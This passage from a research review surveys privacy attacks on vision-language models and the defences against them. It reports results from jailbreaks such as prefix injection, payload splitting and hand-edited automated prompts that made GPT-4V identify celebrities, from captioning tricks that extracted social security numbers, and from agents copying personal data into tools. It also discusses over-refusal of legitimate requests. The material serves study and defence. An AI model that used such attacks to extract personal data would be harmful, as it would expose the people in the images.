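Several of the attacks require the model to write other text before it answers. The opening that prefix injection demands is already longer than the limit, so a model that obeys produces neither a refusal nor any personal data. A sound judge would score such a model at 100% for compliance and zero for disclosure. These are the printed figures for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-VL 8B if the column shows compliance, which is the best evidence that the row is mislabelled. The zero in the disclosure column is therefore not evidence of whether prefix injection works.

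In payload splitting, the model has to write out the joined question before answering it. A typical question takes up more than half of the output limit, and any introductory words take up more. The low disclosure rates for this attack may therefore come from the limit rather than from refusals. The few-shot JSON prompt calls for a whole dataset, so a model that starts by copying the examples would never reach the question about the photograph. LLaVA 1.5 13B may have disclosed more than the other models under this attack because it skipped the copying and answered immediately.

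Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had already found that changing the number of generated tokens could alter an attack's success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for phrases. In *HarmBench*, their framework for testing attacks and defences, they fixed the length at 512 tokens. They also checked whether judges could handle answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, since a limit of 20 tokens would usually cut off the compliant part.

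Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing plain requests with the same generation settings as the attacks. *PII-VisBench* seems to do so, since it reports the same output limit for the whole study. But a limit that barely affects the plain questions can make an attack fail, so the comparison probably underestimates what the attacks can do. The limit affects refusal suppression and Evil Confidant least, because they require little or no extra text before the answer.

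Style injection is at a disadvantage for a different reason: it bans punctuation, so a model that follows the instruction can't write a valid email address. A fair test would set a length limit that leaves room for the answer each attack asks for, and would leave out combinations of attack and data that can't succeed.

### How far the judges agree

People also labelled 200 of the answers, and the three judges' labels matched theirs 92% of the time on average. This comparison must have been about refusals, because one of the judges is a phrase search, which can detect only refusals. It therefore doesn't show how reliably Qwen3Guard recognises a disclosure.

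The judges also disagree more often than an accuracy of 92% would allow. When the three give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Their error rates on the 200 answers were 10.5%, 6.5% and 7%, so they disagreed on at most 24% of them. Across the full set of plain questions, they disagreed on about a third of the answers from LLaVA 1.5 13B and slightly more of those from Gemma 3 4B. They disagreed on 58% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers about the most visible people, so the average judge was wrong on at least 19% of those. They agreed almost completely on Llama 3.2 11B. The judges' error rates on some models, including two of the four that the researchers attacked, are therefore much higher than the overall accuracy suggests.

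Many answers are neither a clear refusal nor a disclosure. When asked for the passport number of a synthetic face, Qwen2.5-VL 7B began to explain that the picture showed only a close-up of a face. Such an answer reveals nothing private, and judges could reasonably disagree about whether it is a refusal. Qwen2.5-VL 7B discloses personal data in about 0.1% of its answers, so its users are well protected whichever label is right. A low refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of privacy risk for models that tend to answer this way.

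### Correct and invented data

*PII-VisBench* counts an answer as a disclosure if it looks like personal data to the judge. The researchers ran two checks on whether the data could be real.

In the first, they checked answers to questions about five kinds of identifier. An answer counted only if it contained a correctly formatted identifier and a safety classifier flagged it. Averaged over all models and both wordings of the questions, this happened for 3.9% of questions about email addresses, 3.1% about phone numbers, 0.6% about passports, 0.5% about driver's licences and 0.3% about social security numbers. Many answers that weren't refusals therefore contained only a placeholder, a malformed string or no identifier.

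A correctly formatted identifier isn't necessarily real. Models gave a well-formed email address for 4.7% of the most visible people and 3.3% of the synthetic faces. The synthetic faces have no email addresses, so the models must have made those up, and they may well have made up many of the addresses they gave for the most visible people.

For the second check, which they added after the preprint, the researchers compared 400 names and dates of birth with information on the web. Nine were correct. Seven of these were among the 100 at high visibility (five names and two dates of birth), two were names at medium visibility, and none were from the other two levels.

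The 7% understates how often a model is right when it does not refuse. The researchers sampled questions at random, so the 100 answers presumably included some refusals. Models refused 47% of questions about the names of the most visible people and 59% of those about their dates of birth. If the sample was typical, roughly 28 of the 53 answers about names were not refusals, and the five correct names are about 18% of those. The same calculation gives about 10% for dates of birth.

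The zero for low-visibility people is also uncertain. The researchers chose these people because a search found little or nothing about them, then checked the answers with a web search. They acknowledge that they had no true values to compare against, so a model could have given a private person's real name without anyone knowing. The zero for synthetic faces is certain because those people don't exist.

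The attack table combines all four levels of visibility, so readers can't use it to tell real disclosures from invented ones. This matters most for LLaVA 1.5 13B. Without an attack, its disclosure rate was 17.5% for the most visible people and 15.9% for synthetic faces, so most of what it disclosed was probably invented. If few-shot JSON did raise its disclosure rate to 30%, the extra answers were probably invented too. Separate results for celebrities and synthetic faces would show whether the attack also brought out facts the model had memorised.

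Shahariar and colleagues still count invented data as a failure of the model, and add that false claims about someone's health or politics can be defamatory. This is a good reason to object to a model that assigns an illness to a stranger, but the disclosure rate doesn't measure how much an attacker could learn. For the two kinds of data the researchers checked, an attacker who believed the answers would usually have been wrong, even about famous people.

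## Tests of face identification and of data visible in the image

*PII-VisBench* mostly asked for facts that its researchers could not check. In other studies, researchers asked for facts they already knew, such as the name of a celebrity in a photograph or a number printed in the image, so they could tell whether a disclosure was true.

### Why models decline to name a face

Someone who photographs a stranger on a train usually can't find out where the stranger lives without first learning their name. A model that identified people by name from their faces would remove that obstacle. The stranger couldn't do much about it, because a face is much harder to change than a stolen password.

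Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* that OpenAI trained GPT-4V not to identify any real person, including celebrities. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Can Large Language Models Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4V?* that people are uploading more and more personal photos, which may end up in a model's training data, and that someone could then misuse the model for facial recognition.

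To make an exception for celebrities, a model would have to identify a person before it could determine whether to answer. Its mistakes would either expose a private person or attach a celebrity's name to a lookalike. A rule against naming anyone avoids both problems, but it blocks many harmless questions and can seem excessive for famous actors, whose names are no secret.

### GPT-4V and the faces of celebrities

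In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks could make GPT-4V name the people in 100 celebrity pictures. They used prompts in English, Chinese and Thai and reported two rates. The attack success rate is the share of answers that contain any real person's name, right or wrong, and the recognition rate is the share that contain the right name. The last column of the table shows the recognition rate divided by the attack success rate.

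| Request | Language | Any real name | Right name | Share of names that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | All three | 0% | 0% | – |
| Prefix injection and refusal suppression | All three | 0% | 0% | – |
| Automated attack | English | 59% | 52% | 88% |
| Automated attack | Chinese | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated attack | Thai | 0% | 0% | – |
| Automated attack, edited by hand | English | 99% | 95% | 96% |
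| Automated attack, edited by hand | Chinese | 82% | 65% | 79% |
| Automated attack, edited by hand | Thai | 54% | 31% | 57% |

The attack success rate and the recognition rate measure different failures. A model that gave computer-generated faces the names of real people would have a high attack success rate without identifying anyone. The recognition rate measures how much an attacker learns.

GPT-4V refused every plain question but correctly named the person in 95% of the pictures under the strongest attack. So safety training had left its ability to recognise these people intact, and only its refusals protected them. Prefix injection and refusal suppression had no effect on their own, although the hand-edited attack included both. This fits the earlier finding that techniques which fail individually succeed in combination.

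The drop in the share of correct names from English to Thai is harder to explain. If the pictures were the same in each language, the model could recognise nearly all of these people, so most of the names marked wrong were for people it could recognise. It may have guessed more in Thai, or the scoring may have missed correct names in Thai script.

Without using any attack, researchers in the same study also asked LLaVA 1.5, an open model from 2023, to name people. It gave a real name 45% to 77% of the time, depending on its size and how much the researchers had compressed it, and the right name 41% to 55% of the time. A safety instruction in the system prompt cut the naming rate from 67% to 8% for one 13-billion-parameter version, but only from 77% to 64% for the matching 7-billion-parameter version.

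The 2024 study by Wu and colleagues used the same two measures on 51 celebrities, 17 each from the United States, China and Thailand, with ten pictures of each. A language model searched for effective prompts, and the attack success rate exceeded 95%. The researchers had listed celebrities GPT-4V could recognise, and they kept only prompts that had produced the right name more than 70% of the time in trials. The result is therefore good evidence that an attacker could get past the refusal, but little evidence of how many people GPT-4V could identify. Neither study included private individuals.

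OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4V, so these success rates don't describe its current models.

### Matching a face to supplied records

*MultiPriv* tests newer models on a related ability. Its researchers invented 40 people and made ten images for each, including portraits, medical reports and vehicle licences. In the re-identification task, a model receives several of these records and must match, for example, a name to a separate portrait. In chained reasoning, it must connect several documents, for example by using the date of a medical examination to find the patient's name and then a home address.

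The benchmark tests whether a model will help someone work out which of the documents they already have belong together. A stalker could use that help, but so could an office clerk sorting an archive. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can name a stranger, because no model can have memorised the people in the benchmark.

The researchers did not use a jailbreak. The table's refusal column gives the range for re-identification and chained reasoning in English and Chinese. The other columns cover all the reasoning tasks, and refusals count as failures in the overall score.

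| Model | Refusals | Overall score | Accuracy when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 34–53% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30–66% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–23% | 46% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0–8% | 81% | not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–3% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0% | 87% | 88% |

(The results call the Claude model Sonnet 4, but the paper's list of tested models has Sonnet 4.5.)

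GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same overall score for different reasons. GPT-5 refused often but was usually right on the questions it answered. Its 91% on those questions may overstate its ability, because the ones it refused could have been harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused much less but completed only 32% of the chained reasoning in English and 11% in Chinese, so most of its failures there were not refusals. A newer version of Gemini that reasoned better without refusing more would be a greater risk to privacy.

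The refusal ranges combine two tasks because the column headings in the published table seem to be swapped. That table shows GPT-5 refusing 93% of the English questions about whether two images belong to the same person, but another shows it answering 57.5% of those questions correctly, and both figures cannot be right. The 93% must belong to the other task, in which the model infers one private fact from another, such as whether a named patient is ill. GPT-5 answered only 1% of those questions correctly. It was evidently far more reluctant to draw private conclusions about someone than to link their documents.

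GPT-5 also refused more often when it reasoned for longer. Its average refusal rate rose from 30% at the lowest reasoning setting to 68% at the highest, and its overall score fell from 50% to 10%. Refusals explain only part of that fall, because GPT-5 would still have scored about 29% at the highest setting if it had kept its accuracy of 91% on the questions it didn't refuse.

Telling GPT-5 to link the evidence step by step raised its score from 52% to 57%. *MultiPriv* reasonably treats this as greater leakage, but the increase seems to have come from more accurate answers rather than fewer refusals. Accuracy on the questions GPT-5 answered rose from 87% to 95%, and dividing each overall score by the corresponding accuracy implies that it answered about 60% of the questions both times.

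On average, the commercial models refused to read out data less often than they refused to reason about it. The two open models in the table almost never refused to do either. When a question asked for a name, address or ID number visible in an image, GPT-5 refused 2% to 3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 2%.

### Forms with emails, phone numbers and social security numbers

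*Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how the task affects whether a model discloses personal data visible in an image. The researchers filled in job applications, loan applications and other forms with invented personal data and asked models for the data in several ways. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are outdated despite the paper's date.

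An attack succeeded if the answer contained the correct string from the image. Each cell in the table gives the success rates for emails, phone numbers and social security numbers, in that order.

| Model | Direct question | Caption | Visual question answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 25 / 70 / 5% | 40 / 70 / 10% | 75 / 70 / 25% |
| GPT-4o | 25 / 45 / 0% | 70 / 75 / 60% | 65 / 75 / 35% |
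| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 / 0 / 0% | 25 / 30 / 5% | 20 / 25 / 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 / 25 / 0% | 30 / 0 / 0% | 25 / 22 / 5% |
| Idefics2 | 84 / 84 / 76% | 70 / 70 / 72% | 83 / 84 / 70% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 50 / 33 / 23% | 10 / 13 / 7% | 35 / 14 / 2% |

The clearest result is for GPT-4o, which refused every direct question about a social security number but gave the number 60% of the time when asked for a caption that included it. The percentages for the two GPT models are all multiples of five, which suggests that each is based on about 20 questions. Even with so few questions, an increase from 0 to 12 disclosures is too large to be due to chance.

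Chen and colleagues suggest that captioning draws the model's attention away from privacy. Mismatched generalisation would explain the result equally well, since safety training probably includes many examples of refusing direct questions about social security numbers but few of refusing to write captions. On the two open models in the table, asking directly worked better than captioning. The researchers think these models had weaker safeguards to get around and were worse at writing captions.

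"Visual question answering" is a misleading label for the last column, because the paper's examples are plain questions about a document, almost the same as its direct questions. Yet GPT-4o disclosed emails 25% of the time under one heading and 65% under the other, so small differences in wording may matter as much as the type of task.

The system prompt in every test also gave the model a short refusal to use if it could not answer for privacy reasons. This may have inflated refusal rates for some models. LLaVA 1.5 refused at least 95% of the direct questions here, but its 7-billion-parameter version refused only about a third in *PII-VisBench*, which gave no such instruction.

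The researchers then tried a defence prompt that told the model to check the image for private information and decline if it found any. On LLaVA 1.6, the success rates of direct questions for the three kinds of data fell from 50%, 33% and 23% to zero. On Idefics2, they went from 84%, 84% and 76% to 86%, 78% and 88%. Chen and colleagues suggest that LLaVA 1.6 was better trained to follow instructions. They didn't measure how often the defended model refused harmless requests, and LLaVA 1.6 may have refused many of those too.

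In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the open models on up to 1,000 images with descriptions containing invented data, so that they could check the models' answers against it. They then showed the models other images and asked for data from memory. Idefics2 produced a social security number from its training set 15% of the time. Guessing can't explain this, because a random nine-digit number would match one of 1,000 numbers about once in a million tries. However, a match could belong to any person in the training set, so the test doesn't show that the model linked a number to the right face.

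The defence prompt didn't help here either. Idefics2's recall of social security numbers rose to 36% with the prompt, and the rates for emails and phone numbers rose too. The paper doesn't explain the increase.

### Answers that disclose and then warn

*VisualLeakBench*, by Wang and colleagues, repeats this kind of test on newer models. Its main privacy test uses 500 synthetic pictures of sticky notes, each with one of eight kinds of data, from birthdays to passwords. The user says they wrote the note and can't read their own handwriting. Another 25 pictures are real screenshots of emails, forms, ID cards and chats.

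| Model | Notes | Screenshots | Notes, with defence | Screenshots, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61% | 50% | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed the data in 372 of the 500 notes, and in 331 of those answers it then added a warning, typically to be careful about sharing such information. A judge that looks for refusals first would mistake the cautious wording in many of these answers for a refusal and never check for the data. Wang and colleagues estimate that such a judge would have put Claude's leak rate at about 28% instead of 74%, a difference of roughly 230 answers.

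The researchers' own judge first searches the answer for the known string and counts a leak if the string appears, whatever else the answer contains. This works because they wrote the notes and know every string.

The warning may help a person reading their own note, but if a program passes the text on to another system, nobody may read it.

#### What the leak rates leave out

The judge counts an answer as safe if even one digit is missing, so a model that misreads the image can be scored as safe. The paper attributes Grok 4's low disclosure rate to its refusals, but misreading could explain part of it. Grok 4 disclosed 77% of four-digit PINs, 51% of birthdays, 24% of phone numbers, 10% of social security numbers and no credit card numbers, so its rate mostly fell as the strings got longer. In one published example, it tried to copy a social security number and left out some digits.

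By contrast, GPT-5.2 read out every birthday and 86% of phone numbers, but only 1% of social security numbers and 2% of credit card numbers. Length can't explain the difference, since phone numbers are longer than social security numbers. As in *PII-VisBench*, the model seems to have learned to withhold certain kinds of numbers.

The disclosure rate also depended on the reason the user gave. On a sample of 96 notes, Claude disclosed 86% of the data when the user claimed to have written the note, 39% when the user cited a compliance check, and 72% when the user claimed to have a visual impairment. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.2 were 36%, 53% and 73%. If a test had used only one of these reasons, the choice of reason would have determined which model appeared to disclose more.

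For Gemini 3 Flash, the defence prompt eliminated leaks on screenshots and plain text but left the rate on notes at exactly 60.6%, which is odd. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence depends on the visual format. The paper doesn't rule out that the instruction never reached the model during the run on notes, which would produce the same figure. The zeros for screenshots are also uncertain, because with 25 pictures the true leak rate could be as high as 13%.

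### From answers to actions

A model that works as an agent can disclose data without including it in its reply to the user. For example, it might read a screenshot, save a summary to a shared notebook and reply only that the task is finished. In a second paper, Wang and colleagues test for this kind of disclosure in four commercial models as of April 2026.

The test used 50 synthetic images containing personal data, drawn from five types of scene such as chats, forms and dashboards. The model could either save a note of useful details for later or email the relevant content to an operations inbox. The tools were simulated, so no data left the test environment. It counted as a leak if the exact data appeared in the text that the model passed to the tool. For comparison, the second column gives the leak rates from a separate test of ordinary answers.

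| Model | Answer | Saved note | Email | Note, with defence | Email, with defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 88% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66% | 96% | 40% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86% | 90% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 84% | 72% | 74% | 6% | 4% |

GPT-5.4's behavior changed the most between the two tests. It usually withheld personal data in its answers but copied it into nearly nine out of ten notes and emails. Its safety training may have dealt mostly with answers to users, but the two tests also used different instructions and may have used different images.

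Across all models and both tools, personal data reached the tool in 79% of runs but appeared in the visible answer in fewer than 1%, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed almost every leak.

The type of tool also mattered. Personal data appeared in only 1% of web search queries. Wang and colleagues suggest that search queries are short and rarely need someone's phone number, whereas a note is supposed to preserve details. If that's right, the low rate reflects what is useful for the task, not concern for privacy.

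The defence prompt cut leaks into notes and emails from 79% to 2%, mainly by stopping the model from using the tool. Without the defence, 17% of runs produced a note or email that left out the sensitive data, which is the ideal result. With it, only 4% did, and in 94% the model took no action and disclosed nothing, which made the agent nearly useless for these screenshots. Only email addresses still leaked, in 20% of the runs that involved them.

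The same defence worked much less well on harmful instructions drawn in the images, reducing the share of runs in which they reached the tools from 85% to 53%. An agent that rarely leaks personal data may therefore still handle other text in an image unsafely.

### What counts as a leak

Benchmark results depend on what counts as a breach. *Multi-PA* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, counts any answer that complies with a private question, whether or not the answer is correct. It groups the questions by whether the model must read data in the image, infer it from clues or recall it from training. On average, the 27 models refused 18% of the reading questions, 25% of the inference questions and 30% of the memory questions. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused 48%, 48% and 67% respectively.

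*MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses three tasks: requests for personal data about celebrities in photographs, for data visible in images, and for data that appeared earlier in a conversation. For visible data, the benchmark lists the leakage rate separately from the refusal rate, so an answer that isn't a refusal need not count as a leak.

Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a locker tag that reads 4417 and asks for the number, and the model answers "4471". *Multi-PA* would count this as a breach if the number were private, because the model complied. *VisualLeakBench* would count it as safe, because the answer doesn't contain the exact number. *Multi-PA*'s method is better for judging whether a model refuses to reveal private data, and *VisualLeakBench*'s for judging whether an attacker obtained it.

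Refusal rates also reward models that refuse everything. *Multi-PA* corrects for this by adding harmless questions about the same kinds of picture, such as the colour of a credit card, and averaging two rates:

$$\text{EtA} = \frac{R_{\text{private}} + (1 - R_{\text{harmless}})}{2}$$

Here $R_{\text{private}}$ and $R_{\text{harmless}}$ are the refusal rates on private and harmless questions, and EtA stands for "Expect-to-Answer". A model that refuses either every question or none scores 50%. The 27 models averaged only 57%. Phi-3-Vision scored highest, at 68%, although it refused 35% of the harmless questions.

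When the researchers asked Phi-3-Vision whether each question was private, it identified only 36% of the private ones, yet it refused to answer 70% of them. Its refusals evidently don't depend on classifying the question correctly when asked.

*MULTITRUST* adds evidence that including an image can make a model less likely to protect personal data in text. When asked to repeat personal data from earlier in a conversation, LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of the time without an image, 26% with an unrelated image and 1.5% with a related one. For MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, the corresponding rates were 100%, 67% and 24%. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The newer studies of blank images found that some later models become more cautious when given one.

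### When reading data aloud is legitimate

A person may need help reading their own prescription, a faded receipt or a form in small print. A blind person may need a model to read every letter that arrives. In these cases the answer gives users only information they are entitled to, and a refusal harms them. *VisualLeakBench* uses prompts that describe such situations, yet it counts a correct reading as a successful attack.

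Chen and colleagues argue that a model raises a privacy problem when it reads out a number in an image. In their view, turning the number into text processes personal data, and European law requires a legal basis for that, such as the person's consent. But a user who uploads their own document and asks for help has given a fairly clear sign of consent, and consent is only one of several possible bases. The American law that Chen and colleagues cite concerns the use of someone else's identity in connection with a crime. Neither law supports the general conclusion that reading out such a number is illegal.

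Their more practical argument is that the company running the model may share the model's answers with suppliers, so writing out the number creates another copy that could spread. This is a real risk, though the company already has the number in the picture.

*Multi-PA* offers a more precise way to think about the question. A doctor may use a model to read a patient's scan, while an insurance company doing the same could violate the patient's privacy. The paper therefore defines private information relative to a group of people $g$. In slightly simplified form,

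$$P_g = \{\,k : k \notin K(g),\; k \in K(o) \text{ for some group } o,\; \text{and } g \text{ has no right to } k\,\}$$

where $K(g)$ is what the group already knows. By this definition, a user's own card number isn't private with respect to that user, because they know it already. For its actual test, however, the benchmark combines the private information of all groups into one set. The card number is then private because strangers don't know it, and a model that reads it to its owner fails.

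Combining the groups is understandable, since a model usually can't tell an honest owner from a thief who uploads the same photograph with the same explanation. But refusing to read a card number often protects very little, because someone with a clear photograph of the card can generally read it without a model. The model makes a bigger difference when there are too many pictures for a person to read. *Multi-PA* gives the example of an attacker who collects images from social media and has a model search them for the few that contain private data.

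A fairer test would show the model the same document in different circumstances and score each answer by whether it suits them. Reading a letter to the person who uploaded it should count as a success, and so should declining to extract phone numbers from a thousand strangers' photographs. For an agent, the test should also record who can open the note or email, because saving a user's phone number in their own address book is different from sending it to a shared inbox.

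## Defences and what they cost

A developer can defend a VLM by cleaning its training data, changing its internal state, or filtering its inputs and outputs. People can also alter photographs of themselves before posting them. The studies of these defences mostly used plain questions, and none ran the seven attacks that Shahariar and colleagues tried on questions about portraits. How well each defence would protect personal data against the six attack families can therefore only be inferred from how it works.

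### Cleaning the training data

VLMs learn to describe people from example descriptions, many of which mention age, race or build. In *Safe-LLaVA*, Kim, Swetha and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to remove such details from the training data of LLaVA 1.5, then retrained the model. When a question asked for someone's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight, GPT-4o replaced the answer with a fixed refusal. When only the answer mentioned one of these details, GPT-4o rewrote the answer in neutral terms, so "an old man feeding pigeons" would become "a person feeding pigeons". It left all other examples unchanged.

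The researchers checked 500 random examples by hand. Of the 146 that had contained biometric details, GPT-4o had removed them from 132, or 90%. If the sample is typical, about 17,500 of the 625,000 training examples still contain such details.

The PRISM benchmark measures explicit refusal and implicit leakage separately. To measure refusal, it prompts the model directly for one of five personal details and counts how often the model declines. A hedged guess, such as "they look older", doesn't count as a refusal. To measure leakage, it prompts the model for a general description and records whether the answer mentions any of those details.

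The same model can score very differently on the two parts. GPT-4o, from 2024, refused every direct question but scored only 36% on the stricter of two leakage measures, which appears to be the share of descriptions free of all five details. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused between 2% and 9% of the direct questions and scored 5% for leakage.

*Safe-LLaVA* reports that the cleaned data improved both refusal and leakage protection. In the published examples, the retrained model declines direct questions and still describes the scene in detail. Its general performance held up on five tests from which the researchers had removed pictures of people, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.4. Those tests can't measure any loss of performance on pictures of people, where a loss is most likely. For example, a blind user who asks which person in a family photograph is her grandmother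 needs the model to mention age.

Simply telling a model to keep biometric details private worked badly. When four open models received such an instruction with 250 PRISM questions, their average refusal rates were at most 9% according to a GPT judge and at most 30% according to a Gemini judge. On one set of about 50 weight questions, the GPT judge counted 2% of Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers as refusals, while the Gemini judge counted 96%. The model probably said the weight was hard to tell, which PRISM's rules don't treat as a refusal.

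The two kinds of cleaning should perform differently against jailbreaks. The fixed refusal teaches the model one stock sentence, which refusal suppression and prefix injection are good at blocking. The neutral descriptions contain no refusal for an attack to remove, but a persona or a few worked examples might still bring back details about age and race, because the image encoder and the language model had already learned about them from other data. Cleaning biometric details also doesn't stop the model from revealing a name on a badge.

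Another option is to edit the training pictures. In *Unsafe2Safe*, Dinh and Jin (2026) altered photographs so that the faces no longer closely resembled the originals. Models trained on the altered photographs were about as accurate as models trained on the unaltered ones. This could stop a VLM from learning which name belongs to a face, leaving no such link for a jailbreak to extract.

### Changing the model's internal state

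*Defeating Cerberus* describes a way to make a trained model refuse requests involving personal data by editing its weights, without further training. The researchers started with 2,000 texts, some containing personal data and some not. They introduced each one with a sentence telling the model whether the text contained private information, and recorded the model's internal vectors at every layer.

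They then paired texts with and without personal data at random and subtracted one vector from the other. For each layer, they looked for the direction $v$ along which these differences $\Delta_i$ were largest overall:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i (v \cdot \Delta_i)^2$$

If personal data is the main thing that separates the pairs, $v$ represents it. To check this, the researchers used how far each text lay along $v$ to predict which text in each new pair contained personal data. In the later layers of Vicuna 7B, the predictions were right more than 95% of the time. The introductory sentences also differed between the two groups, so $v$ may partly represent words such as "sensitive".

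The last step adds a multiple of $v$ to the weights $W$ of selected layers, which were layers 15 to 25 in Vicuna 7B:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + c\,v$$

This defence pushes the model's internal state towards "this is private" on every input. The push should be strong enough to cause a refusal when personal data is present, but too weak to cause one otherwise. With Mistral 7B, the usable values of its strength, $c$, lay between about 0.4 and 0.6. Below that range the protection declined, and above it the model began to refuse harmless requests.

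The main tests used LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 vision-language model design, with three language models. The researchers made images showing either a table of invented personal data or a celebrity portrait next to invented contact details. The table gives refusal rates for these images and for unrelated harmless questions.

| Language model | Defence | Data tables | Portraits with contact details | Harmless questions |
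| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Reminder in the prompt | 65.2% | 50.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Edited weights | 100% | 95.4% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | None | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Reminder in the prompt | 81.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Edited weights | 90.9% | 84.5% | 0.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | None | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | Reminder in the prompt | 91.9% | 66.5% | 0.7% |
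| Vicuna 13B | Edited weights | 100% | 89.2% | 0% |

For the portraits, the edit did barely better than a reminder on Vicuna 7B. Moving the reminder to the system message made both Vicuna models refuse everything, including the harmless questions.

The edit also worked on real scanned documents. With the edit, six language models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 72B, refused 90% to 97% of questions about documents with personal data and 0.1% to 6.5% of questions about documents without it.

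The effect on useful answers is less clear than it appears from these figures. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained certain stock phrases or was nonsense. For harmless questions, they checked whether the model refused, not whether its answers were still correct. The edited model also can't make exceptions for people asking about their own documents, so someone who photographs her own lease and asks for the landlord's phone number would probably be refused.

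All the requests for personal data were plain questions, not jailbreak prompts. The edit might resist prefix injection better than ordinary safety training does, because it keeps acting after the first few words of the answer. Payload splitting should help an attacker little when the data is printed in the picture, since the model still has to read it there. The effects of personas and few-shot examples are harder to predict.

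A portrait without text may be a bigger problem than any of these attacks. The method derives its direction from texts that contain personal data, so a request to recall or guess the pictured person's address might not trigger the refusal. According to the paper, the method also fails on models that have never learned to refuse, because it only strengthens existing behaviour.

Wei, Li and colleagues' method, which removes the shift that an image causes in a model's vectors, also relies on a direction fixed in advance. Dang and colleagues avoid this in TERM, their defence for text models. TERM compares how widely the model spreads its attention while reading the prompt and while answering. If attention stays more spread out during the answer, TERM reduces or reverses what one layer adds to the model's internal state. Across seven jailbreaks, it blocked an average of 97% and 98% of attacks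 on two of its three main test models. These tests used no images, and the attacks sought harmful text rather than personal data.

### Altering the photograph

People can't retrain the models that others use on their photographs, but they could apply the defence in *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) before posting them. Like a pixel attack, it makes small changes to an image's pixels, but these changes make a VLM less likely to describe the person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight.

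The researchers used Safe-LLaVA's original and cleaned examples to find two directions in a model's internal vectors. One leads from descriptions that mention biometric details to descriptions that leave them out. The other leads from answering direct questions to refusing them. The directions are nearly at right angles, so moving along one produces little movement along the other. An automated search changes a photograph's pixels until the photograph shifts the model's vectors in the desired direction, without changing any colour value by more than 26 out of 255. The search takes about 15 seconds per photograph on a server GPU and needs full access to at least one open VLM.

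The researchers tested the method on 400 photographs, making three requests for a description and asking one direct question about each. The table shows the reduction in biometric mentions, the refusal rate for direct questions, and accuracy on OK-VQA, a test of ordinary questions about pictures.

| Model | Aim of the changes | Fewer mentions | Refusals | OK-VQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
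| LLaVA 1.5 | Unaltered photo | – | 2.8% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Neutral descriptions | 59.8% | – | 47.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Refusals | – | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Both | 47.8% | 53.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Unaltered photo | – | 9.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Neutral descriptions | 69.4% | – | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Refusals | – | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Both | 58.8% | 43.7% | 40.3% |

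The paper's headline figure, an 86% reduction in mentions, comes from InternVL3 with changes aimed only at descriptions. The results for changes with both aims are more realistic, because a person posting a photograph can't know what others will ask about it. In those results, protection is moderate and the models lose about a third of their accuracy on ordinary questions. Gender was the hardest detail to hide. On LLaVA 1.5, mentions of it fell by only 23%, because "he" and "she" are hard to avoid in a description.

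#### Other models and other wordings

The protection also works on models that were not used to create it, but it is much weaker. The next table shows how much mentions fell when the researchers altered a picture using one model and showed it to another. Random noise of the same size serves as a control.

| Model shown the photo | Random noise | Made with LLaVA 1.5 | Made with Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
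| InternVL3 | 7.0% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| GLM-4V | 13.5% | 37.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The method beat random noise in every combination, so the effect is real. But on the commercial models its advantage was 3 to 14 percentage points, and most biometric mentions remained. These models are no longer current.

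Xing and colleagues say that the changes generalise to new prompts, but those prompts were the OK-VQA questions, which measure whether the picture is still useful. The privacy tests used the same question templates as the search, so it is unknown how well the protection works when a question about race or age is reworded.

Image compression weakens the protection further. Saving the altered pictures as high-quality JPEGs reduced the refusal rate on LLaVA 1.5 from 73% to 45%, and stronger compression reduced it to 24%. Many websites compress uploads automatically, and anyone trying to defeat the protection could compress the pictures on purpose.

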